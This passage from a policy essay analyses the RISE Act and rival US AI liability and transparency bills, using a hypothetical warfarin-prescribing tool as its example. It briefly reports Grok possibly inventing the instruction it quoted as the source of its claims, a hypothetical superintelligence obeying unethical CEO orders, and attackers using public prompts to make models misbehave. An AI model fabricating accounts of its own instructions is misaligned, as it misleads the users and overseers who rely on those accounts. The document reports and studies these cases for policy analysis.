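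The experiments are a rough guide to real trials. Participants read a single cancer scenario and heard no competing expert witnesses. The physician in the scenario chose between two known doses, while the one in the warfarin case overlooked an interaction. Participants also did not divide fault between a physician and a developer, and were not told that the developer was immune. A jury that knew the physician was the patient's only source of compensation might judge her more harshly.

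### Bills that would make developers more liable

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The RISE Act fits poorly with that approach because it would block some of those lawsuits. Several other proposals in Congress would make developers easier to sue or give them new duties.

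The most detailed proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken express warranties. Developers would also face strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects. The bill counts financial loss as harm, which would help clients of lawyers and financial advisers. It would also prevent developers from using contracts to waive clients' rights, and states could keep stronger protections.

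Under this bill, the warfarin patient could bring a strict liability claim against the software company. To show the tool's design was defective, she might point to a reasonable alternative, such as an automatic check against a drug-interaction database. The clinic would not be liable under the bill merely for using the tool as intended, but the physician would apparently remain liable for malpractice under state law.

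The AI LEAD Act is less clear about how to divide a loss. If a developer and a business using its product both contributed to the harm, each could be "jointly and severally liable for the portion" it caused. Joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the whole loss, so courts would have to decide what the phrase means.

The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Congress has not passed it. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have since introduced another bill, which would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). AI agents are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Hawley's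 position conflicts with that of much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act was still a draft when Wu reported on it on October 7, 2026. It would clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described its purpose more broadly, as helping people harmed by emerging AI systems sue for damages. If the final text covered only agents, it might not help the warfarin patient, whose physician received a recommendation from the tool and wrote the prescription herself. It would be more likely to cover a tool that sent the prescription to the pharmacy on its own.

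Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, is broader. It would require both developers and the businesses that deploy AI to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

The duty of care that Senate leaders have been negotiating is narrow. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that it would apply only to the most advanced models. Companies would have to design these models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. The draft would block state laws on certain risks of this kind, not all state AI laws. The duty would almost certainly not cover a wrong prescription for one patient, and the reported terms did not include a right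 for injured people to sue.

Stan noted that negotiators had not published a text by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month. Senator Ted Cruz told them that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

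## Would the disclosure conditions make AI safer?

The RISE Act would not make anyone test a model more carefully or repair one that fails. Its disclosures could improve safety only if people outside the company read them and then pressed the company to fix a problem or used the product more cautiously.

### Why some safety advocates welcomed the bill

After Grok made claims about "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI blamed a rogue employee and published the chatbot's system prompt. The AI Futures Project argued in an essay on the episode that the prompt is the easiest place to bias a model, and that nobody could tamper with a public prompt without other people noticing.

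The Grok episode is imperfect evidence for this. The essay quotes an instruction to treat the claims as real and to bring them up even when irrelevant, but the wording came from Grok itself. According to the essay's footnotes, Grok may have invented it, and the command may have entered through a separate tool, in which case a public prompt would not have revealed it.

Google's Gemini is a clearer example. In 2024, its image generator drew Black and brown Vikings and Nazi soldiers because its prompt included an instruction to specify different genders and ethnicities. That instruction was followed by "Do not mention or reveal these guidelines." Anyone who had read the prompt could have predicted the problem.

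A company could also train a bias into the model, which would leave no trace in the prompt, so the AI Futures Project also asked for the document on a model's intended values. Its long-term concern is that a company might tell a superintelligent system to obey the chief executive's orders even when they are unethical. If the document were public, people could object before the system became too powerful to correct.

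The RISE Act's model specification would include both the prompt and that document, but the specification would record how a company wanted its model to behave, which can differ from how the model actually behaves. The software company in the warfarin case could have instructed its tool to flag every dangerous drug interaction, and the tool could still have missed the one in that case.

A company might also publish one prompt and use another. The AI Futures Project expects ordinary penalties for corporate lying to deter this, and recommends legal protection for employees who report it, which S. 2081 does not provide. But a developer that claimed immunity would have to defend its documents in court, where an injured patient's lawyers could ask to see the real prompt.

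### Testing Kokotajlo's reservations

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project endorsed the bill only tentatively. The bill would let a company keep its specification secret if it accepted liability, and according to VentureBeat, Kokotajlo warned about this in a post on X.

Public descriptions have been confusing about whether the bill requires disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's office quoted her as saying that it "requires AI developers to publicly disclose model specifications", and VentureBeat called it a transparency mandate. Another press account said that it does not require companies to disclose their systems' goals and instructions. That is true, but it leaves out that a developer must publish those instructions to qualify for immunity.

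The RISE Act makes disclosure a condition of its safe harbor, so a company that hides its prompt doesn't violate the Act but gives up a defense it might want in a later lawsuit. Under a mandate, the same company would be breaking the law, and a regulator could penalize it even if nobody had been harmed.

How many companies would publish their prompts depends on how much the immunity is worth to them. For example, a developer would keep its prompts secret if it expected to lose $200,000 a year to lawsuits over professional use but $1 million a year in business from publishing. A company that sells only to hospitals may fear lawsuits more, but one that sells mostly to consumers has little to gain from immunity that covers only professional use. A company whose prompts include an instruction that would outrage the public has a particularly strong reason to keep them secret.

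The bill also gives a developer no reason to disclose anything about a model that only its own staff use. That is a large gap for people worried about superintelligence, because a dangerous system could do harm inside the company before any doctor or lawyer had access to it.

According to VentureBeat, Kokotajlo's second reservation was that 30 days between a release and the required disclosure could be too long in a crisis. This is partly mistaken, because the 30 days apply only to updates, not to the first release.

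The concern is reasonable for those updates. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 treatment plans a day and misses a dangerous interaction in one of every 500. It would make that error about 60 times in the 30 days after the company discovered the flaw. The update rule would also offer weak protection against another rogue employee. If someone changed a prompt and the company reversed the change a week later, the altered prompt might never appear in public. It is also unclear whether an edited prompt would count as a "new version" of the product, because the bill does not define the phrase.

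Kokotajlo also feared that companies would black out too much and claim to be protecting intellectual property, and he suggested making them explain how each redaction serves the public interest. The bill only requires them to explain in writing why a passage is a trade secret, and no one would check those explanations before a lawsuit. The AI Futures Project's essay had suggested a stronger check, having outside experts read a sensitive passage and confirm that it contains nothing alarming.

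The bill may also require too much disclosure because it allows no redactions for security. VentureBeat noted that attackers could also use public prompts and known failure modes to design inputs that make a model misbehave.

### Model cards without audits

Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group, objected that without outside audits, model cards could create a false sense of security. ARI did not endorse the bill.

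Suppose the warfarin tool's model card reports that it caught 97% of dangerous drug interactions in a test. A physician reading the card could not tell whether the test cases were also in the model's training data. If they were, the model may have memorized the answers, and it could perform much worse on new patients.

Companies rarely give readers enough information to rule this out. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 13 major developers for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that none adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests. Twelve had published results from capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM had released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat those tests.

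The RISE Act would require developers to describe their evaluation methods, which might expose a weak test, but it would not require an independent party to repeat the test. Because the bill would judge a developer's disclosures against those of its peers, a model card that omits the overlap between training and test data could still qualify if no one else in the industry reports it.

Audits can fail too. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, discussed an Illinois law that requires audits of frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models. He argued that auditors paid by the developers will compete to cause them the least trouble. The draft Great American AI Act would address this by having a federal agency license auditors and write conflict-of-interest rules, but Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor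 concluded that a company's protections were inadequate. Those audits would also focus on catastrophic risks, so they would probably not catch a missing warning about warfarin.

### What companies disclose without immunity

The Transparency Index gives some idea of what the bill would add. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has published the default system prompt for at least one way of using its model. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on six more from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could dispute the results.

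The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. The average was down from 58 in 2024, partly because the test was harder. Fifty-five of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, and the group of companies was also different.

Companies were relatively open about their instructions, averaging 67% on the four indicators that covered model behavior, including the system prompt. Even xAI met three of the four. The RISE Act's conditions are stricter than these indicators, because a company could earn the system-prompt point without publishing its guidance to raters or the prompts for its other products.

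The 13 developers disclosed much less about other things that belong in the bill's model card. Their average scores were 31% for disclosing how they acquired training data and 15% for disclosing the data's basic properties, such as its size and languages. Only four had tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time.

Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits explains part of this pattern, since a company that reports a risk may make it easier for injured customers to sue. This is probably the best argument for linking disclosure to immunity. A frank model card is useful evidence for a plaintiff, so a developer has less reason to withhold information if it is immune from the claim.

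But the RISE Act would remove only part of that fear. A consumer who used the same model without a professional could still sue and use the card as evidence. Wan and colleagues identify copyright suits as a reason for secrecy about training data, and the immunity would not cover those suits either, because a claim that a company copied someone's books is not a claim about an "error". Listing its sources might even make such a suit against the company more likely.

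Some companies already disclose a great deal without immunity. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68. One likely reason is that business customers take on some of a model's risks and want to know about them before they buy. Hospitals and law firms might be able to apply the same pressure, although the index did not cover the smaller software companies that build many professional tools.

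### Documents that change without notice

Disclosures also have to stay useful after companies revise them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied how companies revise their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to testing models for catastrophic dangers and explain what they will do if they find any. Twelve developers had published frameworks, and seven had at least two labeled versions to compare.

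For each change that materially altered a commitment, Zhu checked whether the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would have informed a reader about it. Of 392 changes, the accounts omitted 118 entirely, or 30%. For another 134, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Together these were 64% of the total. The figures exclude four revisions for which xAI published no account.

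About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies did not clearly report 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in one revision, but the same revision deleted a numerical example (a doubling in the pace of AI research) from a danger threshold.

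The 64% figure is less reliable than the 30%. Zhu used AI models to help classify the changes and to check the results, and no other person classified them independently. The models' classifications mostly matched on which changes a company had failed to mention, but often differed on whether it had described a change fully or only in part.

The RISE Act doesn't require safety frameworks, so this is only indirect evidence about its likely effects. But companies could revise model cards and specifications in the same way. The bill requires developers to keep these documents up to date, but it doesn't require them to list changes or preserve old versions. A clinic that read a model card in January could easily miss a limitation that the company added in June.

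### Mandates without this immunity

Congress could require disclosure without offering immunity. Dean Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), a draft statute, would require it from large developers. Ball had previously advised the Trump White House on AI. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094; U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House with a Republican and another Democrat. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act. California already mandates disclosure under S.B. 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

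| Measure | Main disclosures | Enforcer | Effect on injured people's suits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's draft | Model specifications and safety frameworks | Federal Trade Commission | Creates no new claim or defense | Private draft |
| H.R. 8094 | Training data, limitations and test results | Federal Trade Commission | No immunity or preemption | In House committee |
| Great American AI Act | Safety frameworks, model cards and incident reports, with audits | Commerce Department | Exempts generally applicable state laws from preemption | Draft; partly reintroduced as H.R. 9925 |
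| California's S.B. 53 | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | State attorney general | No immunity | In force since January 2026 |

Ball's draft is nearly the opposite of the RISE Act on lawsuits. It describes tort law, which lets injured people sue, as better suited than fixed regulations to a fast-changing technology. It would block some new state rules on AI development for three years but leave the common law in place. It would also fix some weaknesses in the RISE Act's disclosures by requiring companies to keep every earlier version of a specification public, with a log of the changes, and to retain unredacted copies for five years.

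H.R. 8094 would be useful to professionals because it covers performance on medical questions, among other subjects. A company that built its product on another developer's model could link to that developer's disclosures and report only its own significant changes. The RISE Act doesn't make clear whether the company could rely on those disclosures at all. H.R. 8094 would let companies redact information to protect security or comply with federal law, but not solely to protect trade secrets.

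ARI supports H.R. 8094. Its spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, told Bloomberg Government that transparency encourages companies to compete on safety (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, objected that the bill seemed designed more to create "further avenues for litigation". The bill gives injured people no new right to sue, but they could use companies' disclosures as evidence. Any benefit would take time, because the Federal Trade Commission would have a year to write the rules, which would apply 90 days later.

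For three years, the Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but not generally applicable laws. Those normally include negligence and product liability law, so the warfarin patient could probably still sue. In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

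None of these federal proposals has become law. PolicySoup's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* lists H.R. 8094 as still in committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

California's experience shows that a mandate can also produce thin documents. Charlie Bullock describes xAI's framework under S.B. 53 as "barebones" and argues that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The law requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing a framework, but a general justification need not identify each change. Zhu found that companies did not clearly report 60% of changes in revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in those completed afterward. The comparison covers only eight revisions, so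 it doesn't prove that the law made reporting worse, but it shows no sign of improvement.

The mandates have gaps that the RISE Act would partly fill. They apply mainly to large developers or the most advanced models, so the small company that sold the warfarin tool might fall outside all of them. The RISE Act is open to companies of any size. It also calls for more detail than the mandates do about the instructions given to a model. Ball's draft would require a full account of a model's intended behavior, but it does not clearly require a company to publish the text of its system prompt, and neither does H.R. 8094 or S.B. 53.

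### Whether developers need immunity to disclose

Large AI companies have shown some willingness to accept mandates in exchange for uniform rules. Bloomberg Government reported that the industry had asked for a single federal transparency standard in place of differing state ones, and that the trade group TechNet supports federal transparency rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted to work with Congress on national safety regulation, Semafor reported. These companies would no doubt also welcome protection from lawsuits, but their public support for federal rules suggests that Congress could secure some disclosure by offering uniform rules alone.

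A better argument for making disclosure voluntary is that companies can challenge a mandate under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A requirement to publish an AI system's intended values might face a similar challenge, although a court could view factual safety information differently. A developer that chose to publish its specification in return for immunity would have a harder time arguing that the government had forced it to speak.
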